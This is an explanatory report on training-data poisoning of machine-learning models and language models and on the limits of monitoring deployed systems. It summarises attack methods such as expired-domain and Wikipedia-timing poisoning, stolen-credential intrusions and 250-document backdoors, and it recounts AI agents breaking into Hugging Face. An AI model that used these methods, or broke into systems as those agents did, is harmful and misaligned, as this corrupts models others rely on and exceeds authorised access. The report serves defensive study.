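# Training-data poisoning and the limits of observability in deployed machine-learning systems

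## What are data poisoning and AI observability, and how are they connected?

Data poisoning means deliberately changing or adding training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. Observability is the ability to infer what a running system is doing from the data it emits. Security researchers developed the first idea, and people who operate software services developed the second. Both apply to machine learning, where a program learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, explains that because a model learns its decision logic from data, an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic.

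*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006. In that attack, researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Researchers have since poisoned malware classifiers, image classifiers and large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

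### The life of a model

A data pipeline is the chain of steps that carries data from its source through collection, labelling and storage into training and retraining. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning operations, lists web scraping, sensors, crowdsourcing and connections to other programs among the usual ways of collecting training data. An email provider building a spam filter mostly uses its own users' mail. Each message needs a label, "spam" or "legitimate", which can come from employees, users who press a button to report spam, or another program. Engineers then remove duplicates, deal with missing values, and store the data in versions so that they can later tell which data went into which model.

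During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The engineers test the result on messages that they kept out of training. If it passes, they deploy it to sort live mail and monitor it from then on. Spammers change their habits, so after some weeks or months the provider retrains the filter on newer messages and the cycle starts again.

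A large language model goes through the same stages, but its training has two phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. No one labels this text by hand, since the token that comes next serves as the correct answer. Post-training includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, preference training on people's comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. It uses far less data than pretraining, and people write or select much of that data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application development. A company that monitors a chatbot may therefore never have seen the data used to train it.

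### Three aims of poisoning

Attackers poison data for one of three purposes, and a spam filter can illustrate all of them.

The crudest kind of poisoning degrades the system's general performance. The security literature calls this availability poisoning because it makes the system unusable. In a 2008 attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers wrote spam messages containing long sequences of words that are common in legitimate email. A filter trained on these messages learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, so it began to block more mail that people wanted (false positives). When this happens often enough, users switch the filter off.

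In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to get a few chosen inputs wrong without changing how it handles the rest. Suppose a criminal plans to send a particular fake invoice to a company's accounts department. If he gets several near-copies of the invoice into the filter's training set with the label "legitimate", the filter may learn to let that invoice through while sorting everything else as before. A variant targets a whole group of messages that share features, such as all mail that mentions a certain supplier.

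A backdoor is a behaviour that poisoning plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a pattern or a feature value. To plant one in a spam filter, an attacker adds an unusual phrase to some of the training messages and has them labelled "legitimate". The filter learns to associate the phrase with harmless mail, so the attacker can later add it to any spam he wants to get past the filter. He doesn't need to know during training what he will send, but he does need access to both the training data and the finished model's input. Gu and colleagues published the first attack of this kind, BadNets, in 2017. They put a small patch on some of the training images and changed their labels, and the classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had chosen.

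A reviewer who read the messages in the invoice example would see that they were mislabelled. In clean-label poisoning, every tampered example has a correct label, so checking the labels does not reveal the tampering. In a clean-label version of the spam-filter backdoor, the attacker sends harmless newsletters that contain his phrase, and anyone who reviews them will agree that they are legitimate. The degradation attack of 2008 also fits the definition, since its messages were spam and were labelled as spam.

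Clean-label attacks matter most where the attacker can submit examples but someone else labels them. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can upload a file to the services that collect suspicious software, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine its label. An attacker who can't choose the labels typically needs more poisoned examples than one who can.

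Research on data poisoning uses several common measures. The poison count is the number of tampered examples, and the poison rate is their share of the whole training set, so 500 tampered messages in a million is a rate of 0.05%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) pairs this with clean performance, which is how well the poisoned model does on ordinary inputs. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs both to be high, because a spam filter that lets through all the attacker's spam but has become noticeably worse at sorting other messages will attract attention.

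Fendley and colleagues also found that researchers use the word "poisoning" inconsistently. Some use it only for attacks in which the attacker changes the data and the victim trains the model. Others include attacks in which the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model that contains the malicious behaviour. The review calls this second kind "model poisoning". A defender may find data poisoning by examining the training data, but a company that downloads a poisoned model may not have that data.

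### Telemetry, drift and ground truth

OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction from a widely used open-source project for collecting operating data from software, describes observability as understanding a system from the outside, without knowledge of its inner workings. The data that the system emits for this purpose is its telemetry, and it comes in three kinds:

- A log is a record of an event with the time at which it happened, for instance that a message arrived at 14:02.
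- A metric is a number that summarises a period, such as requests per second, the error rate or the percentage of this hour's mail that the filter blocked.
- A trace follows one request on its path through the system, so that an engineer can see a single message pass from the mail server to the filter and on to the inbox, and how long each step took.

Engineers built these tools mainly to find faults. Even ordinary software can run without interruption and still do the wrong thing. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the cart when the customer clicks on them. The problem is much greater in machine learning. A spam filter that misjudges a message returns its answer as fast as usual, in the correct format and without an error code, so neither the response time nor the error rate shows that the answer is wrong.

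AI observability therefore adds the model's behaviour to what operators watch. They record inputs and outputs, compare recent inputs with the training data, and check predictions against correct answers where they have them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) distinguish "functionality" monitoring, which checks whether a system continues to work as intended, from "operational" monitoring, which checks whether its infrastructure delivers consistent service. Only operational monitoring resembles what a web shop has always done. Their other four categories are human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. They derived the scheme from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, focusing mainly on generative AI. Generative models are harder to monitor because the same input can produce different outputs, and tests before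 release cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The practice is still young, and one workshop participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

Much of this monitoring looks for drift. Data drift is a change over time in the statistical distribution of the inputs to a deployed model. The NSA gives the example of a data supplier that switches from miles to kilometres. The software accepts the new numbers, but the model was trained on distances in miles. For the spam filter, data drift might occur if the provider gains many customers who write in Portuguese.

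Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If criminals begin to copy a real courier company's delivery notices word for word, the same text that used to indicate a legitimate message may now indicate fraud. In a similar example, which the NSA calls data drift, employees open files after a merger that they never opened before, and a security system may mistake their new habits for an intrusion. A drift detector, which is a statistical test or model that flags inputs or periods that differ from the training data, can miss concept drift if the inputs look the same as before.

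To notice such a change reliably, operators need ground truth, the correct answers to check predictions against. Spam filters get some of it within minutes from users who report messages, but most people delete spam without reporting it. In other applications, ground truth arrives after weeks or never.

### How poisoning and monitoring connect

Poisoning changes what a model learns without breaking any software. The training program runs as designed on malicious data and produces a valid model file, so a scan for malicious code finds none. Operators therefore hope that monitoring the model's behaviour will reveal the damage.

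Vassilev and colleagues state that operators can usually detect availability poisoning, which degrades a model's general performance, because it causes a large drop in standard metrics. For a spam filter, these include accuracy, precision (the share of blocked messages that really were spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocked). They would still prefer to prevent the damage during training, since users have already felt it by the time a deployed model's metrics drop. Targeted attacks and backdoors are much harder to detect with these metrics because they alter the model's answers on only a small part of its traffic.

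The NSA advises operators to treat gradual change as a sign of drift and abrupt, dramatic change as a sign of poisoning. That advice assumes an attacker who wants a large effect quickly, so it suits the first aim of poisoning better than the other two. An attacker who plants a backdoor has good reason to avoid a visible jump.

Attackers can also poison a model through its monitoring data. Operators who record live inputs often retrain the model on them, so anyone who can influence those inputs can influence the next version. Vassilev and colleagues describe this for detectors that guard industrial plants against cyberattacks. A plant's normal signals shift slowly as it operates, so engineers retrain the detector on recent operating data. An attacker can exploit this by imitating the signals that corrupted sensors would produce. The detector learns to treat those signals as normal and raises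 no alarm during the real attack.

In the few documented cases outside the laboratory, attackers acted after the model's release and counted on its being updated, according to Vassilev and colleagues, who collected the incidents. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and withdrew it less than 24 hours later, after users had poisoned it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that other malicious messages would get through. On VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies suspicious files, someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which caused it to be misclassified. Vassilev and colleagues also caution that poisoning is difficult in the real world because it requires some control over the training process. Retraining on public input makes that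 control easier to get. The NSA therefore wants organisations to secure new data and user feedback to the same standard as the original training data.

### Attacks that leave the parameters alone

People often use "poisoning" for two attacks on language models that work differently. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the model reads while it is in use, such as a web page that a user asks it to summarise. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. In retrieval tampering, the attacker changes documents in a collection that the system searches before it answers, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The altered document may contain hidden instructions, which makes the attack a form of prompt injection, or false statements that the model repeats. The name PoisonedRAG,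 which Zou and colleagues gave their 2024 attack on such document collections, adds to the confusion.

Neither attack changes the model's parameters. Once the operator deletes the web page or restores the document, the attack no longer affects the model's next answer. Deleting a poisoned training example after training does not remove its influence, because the parameters already reflect it, so the operator has to retrain or otherwise modify the model. A complete log of a request will contain any injected instruction, since it was part of the model's input, while the log of a backdoored answer shows only a trigger that may look like any other word. These attacks remain distinct from training-data poisoning only as long as the operator does not train on what the system has read. If a company fine-tunes a model on its chatbot's saved conversations, injected text can become training data.

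### A fraud classifier as a running example

Later figures refer to an invented payments company, which uses a classifier to estimate how likely each card payment is to be fraudulent and blocks those with high scores. The classifier scores 10 million payments a month, or about four a second. The company retrains it every month on its own payment history. Correct labels arrive up to 60 days late, because customers may not notice a false charge until they read a statement. Storage is expensive, so the company keeps a full record (the input as the model received it, the score and the trace) for only 1% of requests. The other 99% still count toward its metrics.

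The delay affects both training and checking. When the company trains a model on 1 July, its labels are final only for payments up to 2 May. It can leave out newer payments and miss the newest kinds of fraud, or include them and accept that some fraud will be labelled "legitimate" because no one has complained yet. The company also cannot judge the new model promptly, because reports about payments from 1 July can come in until 30 August, when the July model has been out of service for a month.

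Sampling limits what an investigator can reconstruct. One per cent of 10 million is 100,000 full records a month, which is more than enough to estimate averages. But if fraudsters send 200 payments containing a trigger in a month, the company should expect to hold full records of about two of them.

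## Where can an attacker get at the training data?

The payments company trains on its own records, so an outsider can change them only by making payments or by breaking into its systems. Developers of image generators and language models are more exposed, because they download much of their data from websites that other people own or edit. Many companies also buy data, pay outsiders to label it, or keep it on a platform that an intruder can enter with one employee's credentials.

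Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker with little money, modest skills and no inside knowledge can place data in collections that developers use to train large models.

### Buying expired domains

Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the pictures from the original websites. Publishers avoid distributing the pictures themselves partly for privacy and copyright reasons, and partly because of their size. The five billion images listed in LAION-5B, for example, would take up several hundred terabytes.

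In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the picture at an address on the dataset's published list, so a developer who downloads the dataset later receives a different picture from the one the list's compilers saw. The attacker can do this by buying a domain name whose owner has stopped paying for it, which lets him decide what appears at all the old addresses on that domain. He doesn't need to know when a developer will download the dataset, since every download after his purchase will include his pictures. He can't add addresses to the list or change its captions.

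Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. Then they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have gained control of at least 0.01% of each dataset by buying domains for less than $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M.

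The table gives their results for some of the datasets, including what an attacker could have controlled for $1,000.

| Dataset | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
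| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 0.1 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |

The paper's text gives the $1,000 figure as a range of 0.02% to 0.79%, but its table lists minimum values from 0.01% to 0.61%. The difference doesn't change the order of magnitude.

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones can be exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of the websites disappeared during that time. On the day it was released, an attacker could have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its data for under $1,000.

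The attack works only if people still download these datasets from the original websites. To check this, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They returned an error message instead of a picture, so they poisoned nothing. About 15 million requests came in each month, many of them from search engines and other programs that had nothing to do with the datasets. The researchers counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset, and at least half of its requests to their domains were for that dataset. Even by this strict count, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned in six months.

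They also tested whether controlling only the pictures was enough, since earlier attacks had assumed that the attacker could write the captions too. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on it. All the replaced images came from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. A version aimed at the image generator Stable Diffusion made its safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

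### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before it is copied for distribution. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site and instead publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, which they use for training. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment has little chance of reaching a training set. But if a malicious edit is online when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the website five minutes later.

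The copying takes nearly a day for the English edition. The program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, publishes the program's progress. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach most articles. They didn't know the true times exactly, so they allowed another half-hour of error and assumed an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the article being copied. In 18 months of past edits, about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

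An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, and one who edits too early gives volunteers time to undo the change. The researchers estimated the share of edits that would avoid both problems as

A(a) = (1/N) × Σ [1 − r(a)] × [1 − m(a)]

where the sum runs over all N articles and *a* is the gap between the predicted snapshot and the edit. For each article, r(a) is the probability that someone reverts the edit before the snapshot, and m(a) is 1 if the edit might come too late and 0 otherwise. With the best choice of *a*, the result was 0.065, or 6.5%.

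The 6.5% figure is the share of malicious edits that would get into the snapshot, so an attacker would have to edit practically every article to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. An attacker who edited 1,000 articles chosen at random could expect about 65 of those edits to get into the snapshot.

The number is also an estimate from past records, because the researchers considered it unethical to make malicious edits. Some of their assumptions make it too low. For instance, they assumed the worst case for the attacker when they were unsure of a snapshot's time, and allowed only one attempt per article. But they also assumed that Wikipedia would take no other defensive measures. It actually limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals' addresses, so they thought a real attacker would probably not reach 6.5%. These defenses matter much less to someone who wants to change a few dozen articles that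 hardly anyone watches.

Wikipedia editions in other languages are often easier targets. The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 of them and found 22 more vulnerable than the English one. The vulnerable share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes it easier to predict when each page will be copied. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, because other good text is scarcer in many languages.

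The effect of a poisoned snapshot depends on how much of the training data comes from it. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much more varied text collection. If 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles contained malicious text, those articles would make up about 0.1% of the Pile.

### How the official guidance reports these figures, and what has been fixed

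The NSA's guidance of May 2025 cites the same costs of $60 and about $1,000 but doesn't mention that $60 buys control of only 0.01% of a dataset. It describes what $60 buys as enough for effective poisoning, which is true of only some attacks. It also states that industry analysis "demonstrated" that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues estimated this figure but did not demonstrate an attack on the live site, and the guidance omits their warning that real attackers would probably achieve less.

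Dataset publishers have partly protected their datasets against split-view poisoning. After the researchers contacted them, the publishers of six datasets, including CC-3M, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, added cryptographic hashes, short codes that no longer match if a picture has changed. The researchers also added an option to check these hashes to img2dataset, the program behind about 75% of the requests they had logged. Developers who don't use the option are still exposed, but they have a reason not to use it, because the check also rejects pictures that have been resized or recompressed for harmless reasons, as many websites do. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

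The paper reports that Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness in Wikipedia's case, but it mentions no change to the snapshots. Two years after the paper first appeared, the NSA still considered both attacks viable threats and was still urging Wikipedia and similar sites to randomise the order of copying or hold edits back for review.

Neither measure helps with a general web crawl, such as Common Crawl's, because no volunteer reviews the pages and there is no trusted original to compare them with. The attacker can put up his own page and wait for the crawler, so he needs no expired domain or careful timing. However, he can't be sure that a particular developer will keep the page after filtering, whereas he can tell fairly precisely from the published lists and snapshots what developers will download.

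### Labellers and data suppliers

People who label or sell data have better access to it than any outsider and could certainly poison it, but there is much less evidence about what they do with that access. The NSA warns that third-party data may contain inaccurate material, by accident or through malice, but cites no case of malice. *Towards Secure MLOps* includes labelling tools among the places where an attacker could bias a model, but gives no example of someone who did. On this evidence, it is an assumption that people who label or sell data have poisoned it.

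What a dishonest labeler could achieve depends on the task. Suppose the payments company hires a contractor to review disputed payments and mark each one as fraudulent or legitimate. A dishonest reviewer could mark all the fraud from one merchant as legitimate, which would be targeted poisoning. He couldn't plant a backdoor on his own, because he can change the labels but not the payments. He would need an accomplice to make payments that contain the trigger. If three reviewers judge each payment and the majority decides, he will have little influence.

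People who write sample answers for a chatbot's post-training have more power, because they create the whole training example. A supplier who delivers a finished dataset controls both the inputs and the labels, and may be the only one who knows where they came from. If that data is compromised, it can also affect companies that never bought it, because, as the NSA points out, it can damage any model built on top of the one it was used to train.

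### Intruders on machine-learning platforms

Companies often keep their training data, training code and finished models on a single machine-learning operations (MLOps) platform. An intruder on that platform can alter the data directly, without having to guess what a developer will download.

*Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, published in January 2025, examines what an attacker could do with stolen credentials on Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI and BigML. Hawkins and Thompson wrote it as members of X-Force Red, an IBM team that breaks into companies' systems at their request. Their attacks did not depend on a flaw in the platforms' software. In the Azure example, the attacker tricks a data scientist into approving a login and receives an access token, which makes the platform treat him as that employee. In the BigML example,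 he finds a key left in a public code repository. In the Vertex AI example, he enters the company's network through a phishing message and copies an engineer's token from her workstation.

All three examples in the article end with the theft of datasets or models. Hawkins and Thompson demonstrate data poisoning in a separate whitepaper, where the attacker either adds material to the raw data or edits the training set directly. They also note a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms. This gap is serious because an intruder with valid credentials looks much like an employee.

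Hawkins's follow-up, *Becoming the trainer*, describes seven scenarios that he and his colleagues carried out for clients. The permissions of the stolen account largely determined what an intruder could do. On Amazon's SageMaker, read-only access to the platform and to the company's file storage was enough to steal a model. Replacing the model also required write access to the storage, but still only read access to SageMaker. The write permission that Hawkins used applies to file storage in general, so an intruder who had it could probably rewrite any training data in the same storage, although none of the seven scenarios includes that step.

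Hawkins uses "model poisoning" to mean replacing a model. He hides a malicious program in the model file, and it runs when someone loads the file. This doesn't change the training data or what the model learns, and a scan for malicious code might find the program.

In another of his scenarios, an intruder reaches the training data through the training code. The intruder finds a token for the company's code repository on a shared drive and uses it to change a project file. The training system automatically fetches and runs the new version, which gives the intruder control of the machine. Such machines can hold training data and often hold passwords for the company's other data stores.

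Suppose an intruder obtains a data scientist's token at the payments company in June. He finds the table that the July model will be trained on and changes 500 labels from "fraud" to "legitimate". If the table contains 10 million payments, the poison rate is 0.005%. The edit cannot appear in the live classifier's telemetry, because he hasn't touched that classifier. The storage system may have logged it, but under the data scientist's name.

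*Towards Secure MLOps* maps attacks of this kind to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques and incidents involving AI systems. The survey divides the attack surface into set-up, development and operation. Most opportunities for data poisoning arise in development, where an attacker might tamper with data as it arrives, misuse a programming notebook with broad permissions, or get a badly configured training job to load a different dataset.

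The survey's evidence is stronger for break-ins than for poisoning. In an authorised exercise on Azure, testers used stolen credentials to raise their access from ordinary user to administrator, then copied sensitive training data and corrupted a model's output. The survey also cites real attacks. In one, a malicious package was disguised as a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and stole keys from developers who installed it. In another, attackers exploited weak access controls in Ray, a system for running machine-learning jobs, to take over computing power and steal data. These attackers reached machines used to build models, but the survey does not report that they altered any training data.

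### What has happened outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset's release. Among the CC-3M domains with more than ten images, they found one, owned by a domain-name speculator who showed an advertisement in place of every image. They found none in LAION-400M, though they could compare only numerical summaries of the images because the original files no longer existed. The searches covered these two datasets up to 2022, so they can't rule out later attacks or attacks on other datasets.

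Most of the better-known cases raise a different problem, which is that the false or offensive material an AI system produces may not have been learned in training. The system may instead have found it on the web a second earlier or copied it from the user, and neither of those is data poisoning.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations, but some of its offensive posts were text that users had told it to repeat. It is therefore impossible to tell from the posts alone how much its parameters had changed.

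The VirusTotal incident, which MITRE ATLAS lists as a case of poisoning, is closer to the training data, because other security companies use the service's files and labels. The misclassified ransomware samples are good evidence that the data was contaminated. To measure the effect on a particular malware detector, its developers would have to train it with and without the submitted files and compare the results.

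The pro-Russian Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish articles favourable to the Kremlin in dozens of languages. Chatbots have repeated some of its claims, occasionally with links to its pages. A link indicates that the chatbot found the article by searching the web while answering, which is retrieval rather than training. If a chatbot repeats such a claim with web search switched off, training is a more likely explanation, but the model may have learned the claim from another outlet, since the network copies much of its material. Comparing models trained before and after the articles appeared would provide better evidence, although other changes in the training data would complicate the comparison.

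Some people poison data openly, as a form of protest or self-defence. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, lets artists alter their pictures in ways that viewers barely notice. An image generator that trains on enough of these pictures begins to confuse subjects and may, for instance, draw a cat when the user asks for a dog. The researchers showed this effect in the laboratory, on models they had trained themselves. An artist who puts such a picture online can't tell whether any company has downloaded it, filtered it out or trained on it. Activists who ask website owners to feed corrupted text to AI companies' crawlers face the same uncertainty. The number of participating sites, or of crawler visits to them, measures exposure but not damage to a model.

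A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 could have had much wider consequences, because developers all over the world download the public datasets and models that the company hosts. The intruders were AI agents. OpenAI (2026) has confirmed that its models were involved, including an internal research prototype that it has since deactivated. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in with a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets to run code on one of the company's machines. This was an ordinary break-in rather than data poisoning, because it would have worked even if no one had ever trained a model on that dataset.

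Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had found unauthorised access to a limited number of internal datasets, but "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that users run on the site). It published a fuller technical report on 27 July. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the report as saying that the agents had obtained permission to write to some systems, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in its released software and no sign that the agents had written to a database from the machines it examined.

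Neither account describes any change to stored training data. But the assurance about tampering applies to public datasets, and the finding about databases applies only to the machines investigators examined. Developers who saved a copy or a hash of a public dataset before 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, can check that dataset themselves.

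## How much tampered data is needed, and what can it make a model do?

An outsider who buys expired domains or times Wikipedia edits can place hundreds or thousands of items in a training set of hundreds of millions. In earlier experiments on pretraining language models, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data. That made larger models look safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to tamper with more of it. Researchers tested this assumption in 2025 and 2026, first with a very simple planted behaviour and then with one that could do real damage.

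### Why a few examples can be enough

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a simple classifier. Suppose the payments company's model gives each feature of a payment a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and converts the sum into *p*, a probability of fraud between 0 and 1. During training, the algorithm compares *p* with the correct answer *y*, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment. It then changes the weight of feature *j* by

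Δw(j) = −η × (p − y) × x(j)

where η is a small step size, and x(j) is 1 if the payment has the feature and 0 if it doesn't.

A payment changes a feature's weight only if it has that feature. A common feature, such as a foreign card, appears in many fraudulent and many legitimate payments, which push its weight in opposite directions. But suppose a criminal gets 200 payments labelled "legitimate" into the training set, all with a delivery code that nobody else uses. Each of the 200 lowers the code's weight, and none of the other 10 million payments raises it again. The same 200 payments would still lower the weight if the company doubled its clean data.

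The formula also shows why clean-label poisoning usually takes more examples. If a payment already looks legitimate, *p* is close to 0, and so is the push. The criminal's ordinary purchases therefore do little to link the code with legitimacy. *Mithridates* (2023), a study of how well training pipelines resist backdoors, cites earlier reports that clean-label attacks needed 0.1% to 1% of the training data. Newer methods need less. *Checkerboard* (2026), in its best result at a very low poison count, reaches a 95.72% attack success rate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, with 20 correctly labelled images, or 0.04% of the training set.

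Two theoretical papers conclude that a trigger works best where clean data is scarce. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) shows that poisoned examples dominate most easily there, and *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) finds that the best trigger changes an input in the direction in which clean data thins out fastest. The 2023 paper also lists the poison rate among the factors that determine success, which seems to contradict the payment example. The two are consistent if the rate that matters is the one among examples that resemble the triggered ones, since nearly all of those may be poisoned even when the rate in the whole training set is tiny.

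This advantage depends on the trigger being rare in clean data. If one in a million ordinary messages contains an attacker's phrase, a training set of a billion messages has about 1,000 clean examples of it, which would outnumber 250 poisoned ones. With such a trigger, the attacker would have to add more poisoned examples as the dataset grew.

A rare trigger also costs the model almost nothing on ordinary inputs. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), which deals with models that classify molecules, gives a simple bound for an idealised backdoor that fires whenever the trigger is present and never otherwise:

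error with backdoor ≤ error without it + P(the trigger occurs naturally and the planted answer is wrong)

Suppose 300 of the company's 10 million payments contain the criminal's code by chance, and three of those are fraudulent. The backdoor would then add at most three errors in 10 million. Real models can be less precise and may also react to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

In large neural networks, most parameters affect how the model handles many different inputs. Training on clean data can therefore weaken a link learned from tampered data, even if the clean data never directly contradicts it. A separate weight for each feature would prevent this. Whether a small number of tampered examples is enough to poison a large language model has to be tested by experiment.

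### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, reported the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to that time. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a given amount of computing power, so the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text.

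That made eight combinations of model and dataset. The researchers tested each with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and ran each setup three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The poison was meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers scattered these documents randomly through the training data.

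To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so gibberish scores far higher than normal prose. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference to the attack's success. In each run, the backdoor appeared after the model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents. With 500 documents, the runs resembled one another even more closely.

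The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard 12 billion. The result was the same for both models, although the poison rate differed by a factor of more than 20.

The researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so 250 is not a precise threshold. Still, the attack looks feasible for one person, who could publish 250 web pages alone. If the attacker relied on timed Wikipedia edits instead, and 6.5% of those edits reached a snapshot, he would have to edit about 3,850 articles.

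### Does the poison count matter in other settings?

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different behaviour, a switch from English to German after the trigger. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers had published its intermediate versions. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Again, models that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate.

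The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch, the group of examples that training uses for a single update. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so additional examples in the same update help less. An attacker whose pages are scattered across a web crawl would rarely have this problem.

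The researchers also tested fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again determined the result, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the full dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

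For the Llama experiment, the researchers fitted an equation to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

*n* is the total number of fine-tuning examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. Under the equation, reaching 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the required number grows very slowly with dataset size. The researchers warn that other equations fit nearly as well, so this one is a poor basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

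The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the amount of clean data changes, but other training choices can change it considerably. When the researchers lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by a factor of 16, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered in Llama's fine-tuning, where putting all the poisoned examples first and then training on enough clean ones brought the success rate close to zero.

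The paper's most important gap is that Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a small imitation of it, they trained the German-switching models to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero for Pythia and below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But this training targeted the planted behaviour, which developers cannot do if they don't know what an attacker has planted.

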